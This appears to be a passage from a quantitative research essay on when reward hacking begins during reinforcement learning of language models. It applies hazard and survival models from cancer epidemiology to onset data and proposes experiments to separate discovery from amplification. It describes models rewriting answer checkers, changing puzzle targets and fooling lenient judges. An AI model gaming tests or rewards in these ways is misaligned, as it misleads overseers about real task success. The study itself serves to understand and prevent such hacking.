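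A range of onset steps can also come from different recipes rather than repeated runs. Wang and colleagues found that onset varied greatly among the quirks they rewarded, but each of the six onsets they dated comes from a different combination of quirk and data set. The spread therefore cannot show how much onset would differ between two runs of the same combination.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt asked for exploits, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that increase was not real hacking, because weak tests also passed honest solutions with bugs.

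A smaller Qwen3 model hacked in all ten of Wong and colleagues' hard-set runs, so the model family alone cannot explain the slow learning. The two studies also used different exploits, prompts and training settings. EleutherAI responded by switching to a model that learned exploits more readily in fine-tuning tests. That is sensible for studying hacking, but published onset steps probably come disproportionately from recipes with early onsets, because researchers tend to repeat recipes that produce hacking within a practical number of steps.

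## From the first sampled exploit to widespread hacking

The step at which half of all rollouts are hacks depends on the lengths of two periods. The first lasts until a run happens to sample the exploit and an update reinforces it. In the second, the exploit spreads from a few rollouts to half of them. The length of the first period can depend entirely on chance. The second should vary less between runs of the same recipe because, as the exploit spreads, each update averages over more rollouts that contain it.

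### The wait for the first exploit

Let p be the probability that a rollout contains the exploit, and N the number of rollouts per step. If rollouts are independent, all N avoid the exploit with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that a step produces the first exploit, given that no earlier step did, is therefore

h = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When Np is well below 1, this sampling hazard is about Np. As long as p stays constant, the average wait is 1/h steps. With 256 rollouts per step, the formula gives:

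| Exploit probability p | Sampling hazard per step | Average wait in steps | Runs with no exploit in 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.6% | 4.4 | Practically none |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 40 | 0.004% |
| 0.001% | 0.26% | 391 | 36% |
| 0.0001% | 0.026% | 3,907 | 90% |

At p = 0.00001 (the third row), chance alone would make runs of the same recipe first sample the exploit at steps far apart. About 5% would sample it by step 20 and half by step 271, while 36% would reach step 400 without sampling it. At p = 0.001, nearly every run samples it within 20 steps, so the timing of the first sample can't explain onsets that differ by a hundred steps. Doubling N roughly halves the wait for a rare exploit, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that onset comes earlier with more rollouts per prompt.

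Measuring such small probabilities before training requires many rollouts. At p = 0.00001, a sample of 100,000 rollouts, about as many as in a whole 400-step run, contains one exploit on average.

The formula also uses the same exploit rate for every problem. Suppose the exploit occurs on only one of 992 problems, in about 1% of the answers to it, so that its average rate is still 0.00001. With 16 rollouts per problem, the step that includes this problem has a 15% chance of producing the exploit, and the other 61 steps in each pass through the data have no chance of producing it. The chance over a whole pass is almost the same as before, but the exploit can now appear only when that one problem comes up in the data order.

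### Why one sample may not be enough

GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so it does not reinforce an exploit on an easy problem if the other 15 answers pass the tests without exploits. If a share q of a group earns the reward, each rewarded answer gets an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q). In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with easily fooled judges, an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts early in training but 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. This may help explain why exploits spread only on the hard prompts.

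To spread, an exploit that works only some of the time must also succeed more often than the model's other answers. In one run, the judge accepted fake system messages on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the starting model's answers. The fake messages hardly spread, although Lyu and colleagues had predicted that they would be the first exploit to do so.

Later updates can also undo a gain. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe how reinforcing one rollout affects another. To a first approximation, an update on rollout j changes the log-probability of rollout i by

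η × A_j × K_ij,

where η is the learning rate, A_j is the advantage of rollout j, and K_ij measures how far the parameter changes that favour one rollout also favour the other. They compared correct solutions to mathematics problems and found that K was much more positive for two solutions by the same method than for two by different methods, where it was weak or negative. By analogy, rewarding one exploit should make similar exploits likelier, while rewarding honest solutions may make them slightly rarer. At p = 0.00001, a run processes about 100,000 other rollouts between one exploit and the next, which leaves plenty of opportunity for a small gain to disappear.

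If each sampled exploit has a probability u of starting lasting growth, the hazard of a successful start is about Npu instead of Np. With u = 0.1, the average wait in the example rises from 391 steps to about 3,900. No published experiment seems to have measured u for reward hacking, but two runs by Lyu and colleagues show that a few sampled exploits can be too few to start lasting growth. In one run, with no planted exploits and a judge that is easy to fool, the model produced five exploits in 76,800 rollouts, and none spread in 300 steps. In the other, the judge was built to accept any answer without a box around its final result, and exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples.

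### Accounting for the growth of a trait

Once updates reinforce an exploit regularly, its share of rollouts can grow. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use for the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w × Δs].

Here, s is the amount of the trait in an output, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. The first term, called selection, is positive when the update favours outputs with more of the trait. The second, called transmission, measures changes in s for a given output. It is zero for an exploit, because the same code is an exploit whichever version of the model writes it.

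If s is 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else, and H is the exploit's share of rollouts, the equation reduces to

ΔH = H × (w_E − 1),

where w_E is the average of w over exploits. If H is exactly zero, it stays at zero however large the reward would have been. This holds for the model's true probabilities. An exploit that is missing from a sample may still have a small positive probability.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the model eventually followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The Price estimate closely tracked this change. Calculating w requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the equation accounts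 for a change that has already happened, and forecasting one requires a further assumption about w.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words.

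### Two laws of amplification

The simplest assumption is that a rare exploit's share grows by the same percentage at every step. Growth has to slow as the share approaches 100%, so it is easier to work with the log-odds, L = log[H / (1 − H)], which can rise at a constant rate r throughout. The log-odds start at log[p / (1 − p)] and reach zero when H is 50%, so the time to 50% is

t = (1/r) × log[(1 − p)/p].

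For small p, this grows with log(1/p). Making an exploit ten times rarer adds the same number of steps, about 2.3/r, wherever it starts.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight language model, assumes instead that a behaviour's growth also depends on how often the model samples it. Suppose exploits earn rewards that are g standard deviations above those of other answers in the same group. The group average is then gH above the others, so exploits have an average advantage of g(1 − H) and other answers have one of −gH. Each behaviour's log-weight changes by its share of the rollouts times its average advantage, times a constant κη that represents the speed of learning. The exploit gains κηgH(1 − H) and the alternatives lose the same amount, so the gap between them changes at the rate

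dL/dt = 2κηg × H(1 − H).

The report calls this a replicator-type equation, after the equation in biology for how a fitter type spreads through a population. The standard replicator equation, dH/dt = rH(1 − H), gives the first law, in which the log-odds rise at a constant rate. The extra factor of H(1 − H) in Reflection AI's version makes a rare exploit grow much more slowly. When 0.1% of rollouts contain the exploit, only that 0.1% pushes directly towards it.

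Writing c for 2κηg and integrating from p to 50% gives

t = (1/c) × [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 log((1 − p)/p)].

For small p, the first term dominates and the time grows roughly with 1/p. The two laws diverge quickly. In this table, r is 0.1 per step, and c is set so that both laws give the same time from 1%:

| Starting share | Steps to 50%, constant rise in log-odds | Steps to 50%, rise proportional to H(1 − H) |
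|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 6 |
| 1% | 46 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 430 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 4,255 |

Under the second law, more of the delay also comes at the beginning. If the hack rate starts at 0.16%, its first doubling takes about half of the time needed to reach 50%, compared with about 11% under the first law. A plot of the hack rate would look flat for most of the run and then rise abruptly, even if updates had been reinforcing the exploit since the first few steps.

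Reflection AI measured H and g at step 0 from a few dozen groups of answers and estimated κη from a single completed run. It then used a companion equation for reward growth to predict the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best of several attempts by the starting model. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting, would spread or shrink under different reward functions. These results support the general approach, but they do not test whether the time to 50% grows with 1/p.

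Both laws become less accurate if the reward advantage changes during training. In GRPO, g can depend on H because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only exploits earn the reward, that standard deviation is proportional to √(H(1 − H)), so g is larger when exploits are rare. The time to 50% then grows with about 1/√p, so an exploit ten times rarer takes roughly three times as long. But a lone success in a group of 16 can't have an advantage above 3.9, so the time grows with 1/p again once the exploit appears in far fewer than one in 16 rollouts.

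*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides answers into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones, and shows that the total share of accepted answers can rise together with the hacked share. GRPO gives a correct answer and a successful exploit the same credit on a given prompt, so the reward gives neither an advantage over the other. Under Reflection AI's assumption, the more common of the two would grow faster. An exploit that starts at 0.1% can then overtake correct answers that start at 20% only if it has another advantage, such as working on problems the model can't solve.

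### Six words in a forest story

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) directly compares exploits with different starting rates. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word. It ran a separate 100-step experiment for each of six words, with 128 rollouts per step. The word serves as the exploit, and a simple search detects it without error.

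The next table adds the average wait for the first sampled exploit, calculated with the sampling-hazard formula, and the time to 50% under each law. Both laws are fitted to the result for "midnight".

| Rewarded word | Baseline rate | Average wait for first sample | Observed steps to 50% | Constant rise in log-odds | Rise proportional to H(1 − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 5.4 | Above 100 | 28 | 161 |
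| Copper | 0.31% | 3.0 | 45 | 25 | 84 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 2.2 | 44 | 23 | 56 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 1.2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 1.0 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Tuesday" is right-censored at step 100, when it appeared in 47.7% of stories, and "whisper" is left-censored.

The first law fits the two words with baselines between 1% and 10% but predicts far too short a time for the rarer words. The second law overestimates the differences between words. A time that grows with 1/√p comes closer for "ocean" and "copper", at 33 and 41 steps, but gives only 58 for "Tuesday". It is also unclear why a 1/√p law would apply. Prime Intellect describes the advantage only as better or worse than the group average, and at rates below 1%, dividing by the standard deviation would produce this effect only with groups of a hundred rollouts or more.

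The baseline rates are much less certain than they look. All six match whole counts out of 640 stories (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535), so the rate for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. If the counts are right, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 0.004% to 0.87% for "Tuesday", about 0.04% to 1.1% for "copper", and about 0.1% to 1.4% for "ocean". The second law would fit the observed times for "copper" and "ocean" if both had true rates of about 0.6%. At the speed that fits "midnight", the first law would need both words to start at about 0.003% or 0.004%, which is below their intervals. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a constant rise in log-odds than against growth with 1/p. But each word had only one run, and a few more runs per word could change any of these times.

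The model may have been slow to learn "Tuesday" partly because the word didn't suit the stories it was already writing. Prime Intellect suggests that the model had to write a different kind of story to fit in a day of the week. As it learned to use "Tuesday", nine other tracked words changed in frequency by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up by 20. Learning "copper" caused almost no such changes, because a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest. "Tuesday" was also rarer to begin with, which may have slowed learning too.

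### What the search phase consists of

Prime Intellect concludes that an early "search" phase takes up most of the time for words with a baseline below 1%, but the numbers do not support this if "search" means waiting to sample the word. At a baseline of 0.16%, the first "Tuesday" should appear after about five steps on average, and a typical run would contain about four in the first 20 steps. Even if the true baseline were 0.04%, the average wait would be only 20 steps. The rest of the delay must come from slow amplification of a word the model was already producing occasionally.

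The phrase is more accurate if search includes the period when the word is present but rare. In another experiment, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver". At first, almost no stories contained it and the hidden reward barely varied. The word then spread to about 50% of stories in roughly 20 steps. The second law predicts this long, flat start and rapid rise for a rare exploit. The variation in the hidden reward peaked when between 34% and 58% of answers contained the word, close to the 50% at which H(1 − H) is largest. This peak is not independent evidence for the law, because the variance of any yes-or-no quantity is highest at 50%.

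The speed of amplification also depended on how much reward the model could get from the visible task. The "silver" experiments kept the same hidden reward but changed how writing rules contributed to the visible score. When an answer had to satisfy every rule, the model almost never scored, and silver reached 50% after 38 steps. Silver took 77 steps to reach 50% when the score was the average of seven rules, which let the model improve gradually. Success at the visible task adds variation to the rewards, so the same bonus for silver amounts to fewer standard deviations, which makes g smaller in Reflection AI's equation.

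Prime Intellect also infers that training can amplify any exploit, however rare, and that rarer exploits just take longer. This goes well beyond the measurements, since the rarest word appeared about once in 640 stories. An exploit with p = 0.00001 is more than 150 times rarer. Under the constant law, at the speed that fits "midnight", it would reach 50% about 50 steps after its first reinforcement. Scaling up the result for "copper" in proportion to 1/p instead gives about 14,000 steps. In a 400-step run, the onset would depend on chance sampling if the first estimate is right. If the second is right, hacking would almost certainly not become common before the run ended.

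### A fixed number of rewarded exploits

Lyu and colleagues' experiments with planted exploits provide a second test with more runs. The feature in their Cox model, "exposure", corresponds to Np counting only accepted exploits.

If an exploit needed a fixed number of rewarded samples to take hold, its onset step would be inversely proportional to its exposure, and a log-log plot of onset step against exposure would have a slope of −1. Lyu and colleagues found a slope of −1.03 across the first exploits to spread in 12 runs. These exploits had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, so the number was far from constant, but exposure still predicted the timing well.

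The observed slope fits the second law better, though less clearly than it first appears. With the five-point onset threshold and exposures between 2 and 10 rewarded exploits per step, a constant rise in log-odds would give a slope of about −0.5, and Reflection AI's equation would give about −1.2. The observed slope is closer to −1.2. It was calculated without the runs that had no onset in 300 steps, which tends to make it look shallower than it is, because an exploit with low exposure is included only if it spreads unusually fast.

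Lyu and colleagues planted only two exploits in each of six later runs, which reached onset at 62% to 73% of the step predicted from the earlier runs. The winning exploits received a similar number of rewards (378 to 670) but multiplied faster. Their average reward rate over the whole period was 2.1 to 3.4 times their starting rate, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the earlier runs. A forecast based on exposure alone does not account for such differences in how fast exploits multiply.

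In three of these six runs, one planted exploit spread first but the other had replaced it by step 300. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, it no longer scores above the group average, and only an exploit that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. Measuring onset across all exploits together would miss this change, because the total hack rate could stay high throughout.

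### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish the start of hacking from its later growth. In CHERRL, their test environment with rewarded quirks, they measure discoverability (how soon the model finds the quirk) by the onset step, and exploitability by the reward's growth after onset.

Hacking began between step 68 and step 478 in six settings and did not occur in the other two. To explain the range, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any onset, and divided the odds of the quirk among good answers by the odds among bad ones. A ratio above 1 means that the quirk was more common in good answers.

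| Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset step | Range across 12 pairs of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |

The quirks with low ratios appeared late. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces a quirk that accompanies good answers and holds back one that accompanies bad answers. In the terms of the Price equation, the quirk covaries with quality as well as with its own bonus. If this is right, the exploit probability p changes before hacking is visible, and the sampling formula with a fixed p would be wrong for these runs. The rank correlation in the table is −0.83, but with six settings and one run of each, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

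Discoverability in this sense covers both the wait for the first sample and much of the amplification that follows, because the onset rule requires the quirk to be common among top-scoring answers. A late onset could mean that the model first sampled the quirk late, or that it sampled the quirk from the start but training reinforced it slowly. Counting the quirk in every batch would distinguish these two cases.

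After onset, the quirk's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every setting except the one that rewarded a rigid format. The likely reason is that the model had trouble producing the format. When Wang and colleagues asked the model to show each quirk, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for the other three types but in only 66% for the format. An exploit can therefore spread slowly because the model often fails to carry it out, even when the reward for success is high.

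An exploit can also be hard to find but easy to amplify. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, and its hack rate peaked at about 60%. A seven-billion-parameter model learned to hack only after fine-tuning had introduced the behaviour, but its rate then peaked at about 96%. The smaller model changed the puzzle's target to match an expression it could write, while the larger one replaced the function that checked the answer.

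## What the shape of the hazard suggests about discovery

Onset can come late because the model takes a long time to find its first exploit or because training amplifies the exploit slowly, and these two causes usually give the hazard different shapes. Researchers might hope to use the onset steps of many runs to infer how models discover an exploit. In the 1950s, cancer researchers tried a similar inference from ages at death, and the difficulties they met also apply to training runs.

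### Constant from the start or after a delay

Suppose a model samples a rare exploit with a fixed probability p in each rollout, and one sample is enough to start rapid amplification. With N rollouts per step, the hazard stays at about Np, so a run that hasn't started reward hacking by step 300 is as likely to start in the next 100 steps as a new run is in its first 100 steps.

If amplification always takes 50 steps, the hazard is zero for the first 50 steps and then constant. If the number of steps varies between runs, the hazard rises gradually.

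Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, used this kind of reasoning to test for random search in another setting. They trained small networks to report whether the number of negative bits among a few relevant positions in a long random string was even or odd. For most of training the networks did no better than chance, and then their error dropped quickly, as if they had found the answer by random search. Random search over the possible sets of bits would have a constant hazard, so some networks should succeed almost at once, but none did in a million trials.

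The lack of early successes does not rule out a random search followed by a fixed delay. But Barak and colleagues also found that networks with the same initial parameters finished at similar times even when they trained on different random data. A random search would have given widely scattered times. They concluded that training makes steady progress towards the answer long before it is visible in the error.

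### Rising hazards and the stages of cancer

Between ages 25 and 74, death rates from several cancers rise with roughly the sixth power of age, so doubling the age multiplies the rate by about 64. *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) examined an earlier suggestion that a cell becomes cancerous only after seven successive changes. It found powers between about 5 and 6.5 for cancers of the digestive organs in men and women.

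The argument needs only a few lines. Let p_j be the small, constant rate of change j. By time t, the probability that the first change has happened is about p₁t, and each further change before the last contributes another factor of t. The last change has to happen now, so it contributes only its rate. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the full result, which for a single cell is

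h(t) ≈ p₁p₂…p_k × t^(k − 1) / (k − 1)!

The factorial appears because the changes must occur in one particular order. While every change is rare, the hazard is Weibull, with shape k equal to the number of stages. *Hazard Rate Functions* (Technion, 2005) shows that with two stages in sequence, the hazard eventually levels off at the rate of the slower stage.

An exploit could need stages too. A model might have to start writing its own test function before it can write one that checks nothing. If both changes are rare, the hazard should at first rise in proportion to t.

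But a second theory fitted the same cancer data. Armitage and Doll (1957), in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, assumed only two changes, the first of which makes a cell's descendants multiply faster than their neighbours. The growing clone then offers more and more cells in which the second change can happen. If a is the rate at which such clones start, b the rate of the second change in a single cell and r the growth rate of the clone, the hazard is

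h(t) = a × {1 − exp[−(b/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]}.

With clones that double in size roughly every five years, this curve fits about as well as a high power of age does between ages 25 and 74. Even if the model is right, the data do not determine a and b separately, because multiplying one and dividing the other by the same factor hardly changes the curve until the hazard nears its upper limit.

The two-stage theory may be the better analogy for training. A harmless habit, such as adding tests to an answer, could spread because it accompanies good answers, and each answer with the habit is then a chance to sample an exploit. More generally, the hazard rises whenever p increases before the first exploit. If p doubles every 50 steps, the hazard also doubles every 50 steps.

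Counting stages can be misleading, as the six runs in which Lyu and colleagues planted two exploits show. Their Weibull shape of about 7 would imply seven stages. If the stages instead had equal average lengths and were not especially rare, their number would be the squared ratio of the mean onset to its standard deviation, or about 31. Neither number is likely to correspond to real stages, because steady growth from similar starting levels is a much simpler explanation.

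Armitage and Doll were careful about this. In 1954 they wrote that fewer than seven stages would be enough if one of the rates increased with age. They also pointed out that deaths from coronary thrombosis and cerebral haemorrhage rise with age in a similar way, and doubted that all these diseases share a mechanism.

### Falling hazards when no run changes

The hazard can fall because runs become safer as they train, or because the riskiest runs hack first and leave the safer ones behind. Statisticians call unobserved differences in risk "frailty".

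Suppose that half of 1,000 runs have a constant hazard of 0.01 per step and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.001. The pooled hazard is the average over the runs that remain unhacked:

| Step | High-risk runs left | Low-risk runs left | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.0055 |
| 100 | 183 | 452 | 0.0036 |
| 200 | 67 | 409 | 0.0023 |
| 400 | 9 | 335 | 0.0012 |

At step 200, for example, the pooled hazard is (67 × 0.01 + 409 × 0.001) / 476, or about 0.0023. It has fallen by more than half, although no run's risk has changed. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The rate could decline even if each person's risk stayed constant, provided some had reformed and others had not.

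All runs of a recipe start from the same model, so lasting differences between them would have to come from something else. If the seed shuffles the prompts, some runs may get an order that makes the exploit more likely. Early updates could also push runs in different directions, for example towards a style of answer in which the exploit is rare.

Pooling several recipes makes a falling hazard even more likely. In a comment published with *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001), Block and Savits recall a study of aircraft air-conditioning systems. Each system had a constant failure rate, but the combined data showed a falling one.

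Frailty also distorts comparisons. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical trial in which half the patients have a hazard of 0.5, the other half have a hazard of 0.1, and treatment halves both. The ratio of the treated group's hazard to the control group's starts at 0.5 but rises to about 0.7 by time 5, because the treatment has kept more high-risk patients alive and they make up a larger share of the treated survivors than of the control survivors. A change to a training recipe that halved the hazard in every run could likewise seem to lose some of its effect over time. Bartlett and colleagues advise reading a hazard as the event rate among the survivors at that time, not as a risk that each of them shares.

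In the limiting case, the low-risk group has a hazard of zero and never hacks. The pooled hazard then falls towards zero, and the survival curve levels off at that group's share of runs. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain that researchers can estimate this share only if they follow subjects beyond the latest time at which a susceptible one would have the event. With shorter follow-up, nobody can tell immune subjects from slow ones. According to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024), judging the plateau by eye can lead researchers to overestimate the immune share. The distinction hardly matters in a 400-step experiment, since 96% of runs with a hazard of 0.0001 per step would also finish without hacking.

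### Falling hazards when runs do change

The risk may also actually fall within each run, for example as the learning rate decays. Deng and colleagues used a cosine schedule, as did Wong and colleagues. A smaller learning rate slows the growth of an exploit after the model first samples it, but does not directly make the model less likely to sample one. If the hazard of onset were proportional to the learning rate, it would be about 4.5 times as high on average in the first half of such a schedule as in the second.

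Growing skill can have a similar effect, because an exploit gains less advantage in a group where more answers pass honestly. But the direction depends on the prompts. Deng and colleagues found that training on easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders. They suggest that this order puts the hard problems together late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. The hazard might then rise late in training rather than fall.

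Wong and colleagues' four unhacked runs on easy problems apparently stayed that way until step 800. Frailty, a decaying learning rate and growing skill could each explain this.

### Distance from onset

In Aalen and Gjessing's alternative view of hazards, an event occurs when a hidden, changing quantity first reaches a boundary. They call the time this happens a first-passage time. In a training run, the quantity could be the log-odds that a rollout contains the exploit, with the onset threshold as the boundary.

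In their main example, a process moves at random between five states, numbered by their distance from the event at 0. It moves one state away from the event at a rate of 1.5 per unit of time and one state closer at a rate of 1.0, except that state 5 has no state beyond it. The event can happen only from state 1, so

h(t) = 1.0 × P(state 1 at time t, given no event so far).

These rates give the following hazards for three starting states:

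| Time | Start in state 1 | Start in state 3 | Start in state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Much later | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

A process that starts in state 1 is at immediate risk, but if the event doesn't happen soon, the process has usually moved away from it, so the hazard falls. A process that starts in state 5 needs at least five moves to reach the event, so the hazard rises slowly. For a start in state 3, the hazard rises and then falls, because some processes go almost directly to the event and most of those that remain are far from it.

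The three columns end at the same value because the surviving processes settle into a fixed spread over the states, called the quasistationary distribution, with 3.7% of them in state 1 and 43% in state 5. Each process keeps moving between states, but the share in state 1 stays the same, and so does the hazard. A constant hazard late in training is therefore weak evidence that the search needs only one lucky sample.

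Every process in this example follows the same rules, so the surviving processes differ only in the states they have reached by chance. The falling hazard therefore does not come from permanent differences in risk.

For reward hacking, the baseline exploit rate would largely determine the starting distance. A recipe whose starting model already uses the exploit in 40% of rollouts begins near a 50% threshold, while one that starts at 0.01% begins far from it. Aalen and Gjessing also show that if two groups differ only in starting distance, their hazards converge over time, but if they drift towards the event at different speeds, their hazards stay different. In a version with continuous movement, doubling the drift quadruples the long-run hazard. The analogy is loose, because exploits spread faster as they become more common and because the learning rate changes.

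Mechanisms other than a starting point at a middle distance can also make a hazard rise and then fall. Vaupel and Yashin produce this shape by combining a group whose hazard rises steadily with an immune group that makes up just 5% of the population. In Technion's example, it comes from two independent tasks that must both be finished, in either order. An exploit with two parts that the model can learn in either order would behave the same way. With Technion's rates of 1 and 1/2, the hazard peaks at about 0.55 and then settles at 0.5, a bump too small to detect in any realistic number of runs.

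### The same onset steps from different mechanisms

More runs would give a better estimate of the hazard, but they would not identify the mechanism behind it, because different mechanisms can produce the same hazard. In another comment on Aalen and Gjessing's paper, Keiding notes that a single set of independent event times cannot separate the hazard of individuals from the mixture of frailties. The 1,000 runs in the frailty example have the same distribution of onset steps as 1,000 runs that all have the same hazard, falling from 0.0055 to 0.0012 over 400 steps, so even a million runs would not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

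The order of two stages can be just as hard to recover. Suppose each stage has a constant hazard, and the search for an exploit takes 400 steps on average and amplification another 100. The hazard of onset rises from zero to 0.0015 at step 100 and 0.0024 at step 400. The hazard is the same if the search averages 100 steps and amplification 400, because the total of two waiting times does not depend on their order. Onset steps alone could not show whether the exploit was hard to find or slow to spread.

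Cancer researchers made progress by changing the dose of a carcinogen. Fisher and Hollomon had proposed, as a rival to the seven-stage theory, that a tumour can grow only from a colony of at least six or seven cancer cells. Their theory also explained the steep rise in cancer rates with age, but it implied that rates should increase with the fifth or sixth power of the dose. In experiments, the rates increased roughly in proportion to the dose, so Armitage and Doll rejected the simple form of the theory.

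Training runs are much easier to manipulate than patients. Researchers can restart a run from a saved state, change one part of the recipe and read every rollout. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Restart from an unhacked checkpoint | Twice as many rollouts per step | First exploit in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare exploit, fixed rate | Same remaining time as a new run | Hazard doubles | Just before onset, at widely varying steps |
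| Fixed rate plus fixed delay | Short remaining time only if the exploit is already spreading | Hazard after the delay doubles | A fixed number of steps before onset |
| Several rare stages | Shorter remaining time after each completed stage | Early hazard more than doubles if sampling drives several stages | After the earlier stages |
| Exploit drifts towards being likely | Shorter remaining time from later checkpoints in every run | Rising hazard curve shifts earlier | At a rising rate |
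| Runs differ in risk | Differs between runs but not between checkpoints of one run | Pooled hazard starts higher and falls faster | Early in high-risk runs |
| Learning rate decays | Longer remaining time from later checkpoints in every run | Higher hazard that still falls | At a steady rate, but later ones take longer to spread |
| Skill crowds out the exploit | Longer remaining time once the model solves most problems | Higher hazard that still falls | Less often as correct answers increase |

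The predictions for rollouts assume that sampling limits the speed of discovery. If the exploit is common from the start, extra rollouts mainly make the updates less noisy, and the typical onset step may hardly change.

### Restarting unhacked runs

In the frailty example, 28% of the runs that are unhacked at step 200 reach onset by step 400. Identical runs with the same falling hazard would also give 28%. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by continuing each unhacked run many times from step 200 with fresh seeds. If the runs were identical, about 28% of the continuations from every checkpoint would hack by step 400. Under frailty, about 87% of the continuations from a high-risk run would hack, compared with 18% from a low-risk one.

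The choice of checkpoint affects how likely a sample is to include high-risk runs. At step 200, only 14% of the unhacked runs are high-risk, so a sample of ten would contain none of them 22% of the time. At step 100, the share is 29%, and the chance of missing them all drops to about 3%. Ten continuations of 200 steps from each of ten runs would still take 20,000 steps, the same as 50 complete runs of 400 steps.

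One run may have completed more stages than another by a given checkpoint, or drifted closer to onset by chance, so differences between checkpoints do not prove that the runs differed from early on. Researchers can test this by saving each run at several steps, such as 50, 100 and 150, and continuing training from each one. If a run's risk is permanent, the remaining time to onset should have the same distribution from every checkpoint. If the run is moving through stages, the remaining time should shorten when it completes one.

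The first continuations should keep the original run's prompt order, so that only the sampling changes. Repeating them with new orders would show how much of a run's risk came from the upcoming prompts.

### Changing the recipe

Deng and colleagues found earlier onsets with more rollouts per prompt (N). Most of the explanations in the table fit that result, so the size of the change is more informative than its direction. If discovery requires only a single rare sample, the hazard should be proportional to N. If sampling also drives several earlier stages, the hazard early in training should grow with a higher power of N, as in Fisher and Hollomon's theory. If p doubles every 50 steps, doubling N moves the whole hazard curve 50 steps earlier.

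GRPO complicates this test. A lone exploit can have an advantage of 7.9 in a group of 64, compared with 3.9 in a group of 16, but the larger group averages over four times as many rollouts, so the exploit's influence on the update is about half as large. Each sampled exploit may then be less likely to start lasting growth in exploits, and the hazard of onset could rise less than fourfold even if sampling is the bottleneck. The hazard of the first exploit avoids this problem because no exploit has yet influenced training.

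Armitage and Doll's analysis of changing exposures suggests a sharper experiment. A brief increase in the rate of the first stage has its largest effect on cancer many years later, whereas an increase in the rate of the last stage affects it immediately. Researchers could use extra rollouts only between steps 50 and 100. If a single sample is enough to trigger onset, the additional onsets should come during those steps or one amplification period later. If the extra rollouts help the model complete an early stage, the hazard should stay higher long after step 100.

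To test whether learning-rate decay makes the hazard fall, researchers could copy each run that has not begun hacking by step 200, then hold the rate constant in one copy and let it decay in the other. If decay is the cause, the hazard should stop falling in the constant-rate copies. If the cause is frailty, meaning that some runs are more prone to hacking than others, the pooled hazard should keep falling in both. If the hazard falls because the model learns to solve tasks honestly and uses the exploit less, a constant rate may make it fall faster, since the model keeps improving. Lengthening the schedule would be a simpler but less controlled test. At step 300, the learning rate is 15% of its peak in a 400-step cosine schedule and 69% in an 800-step one.

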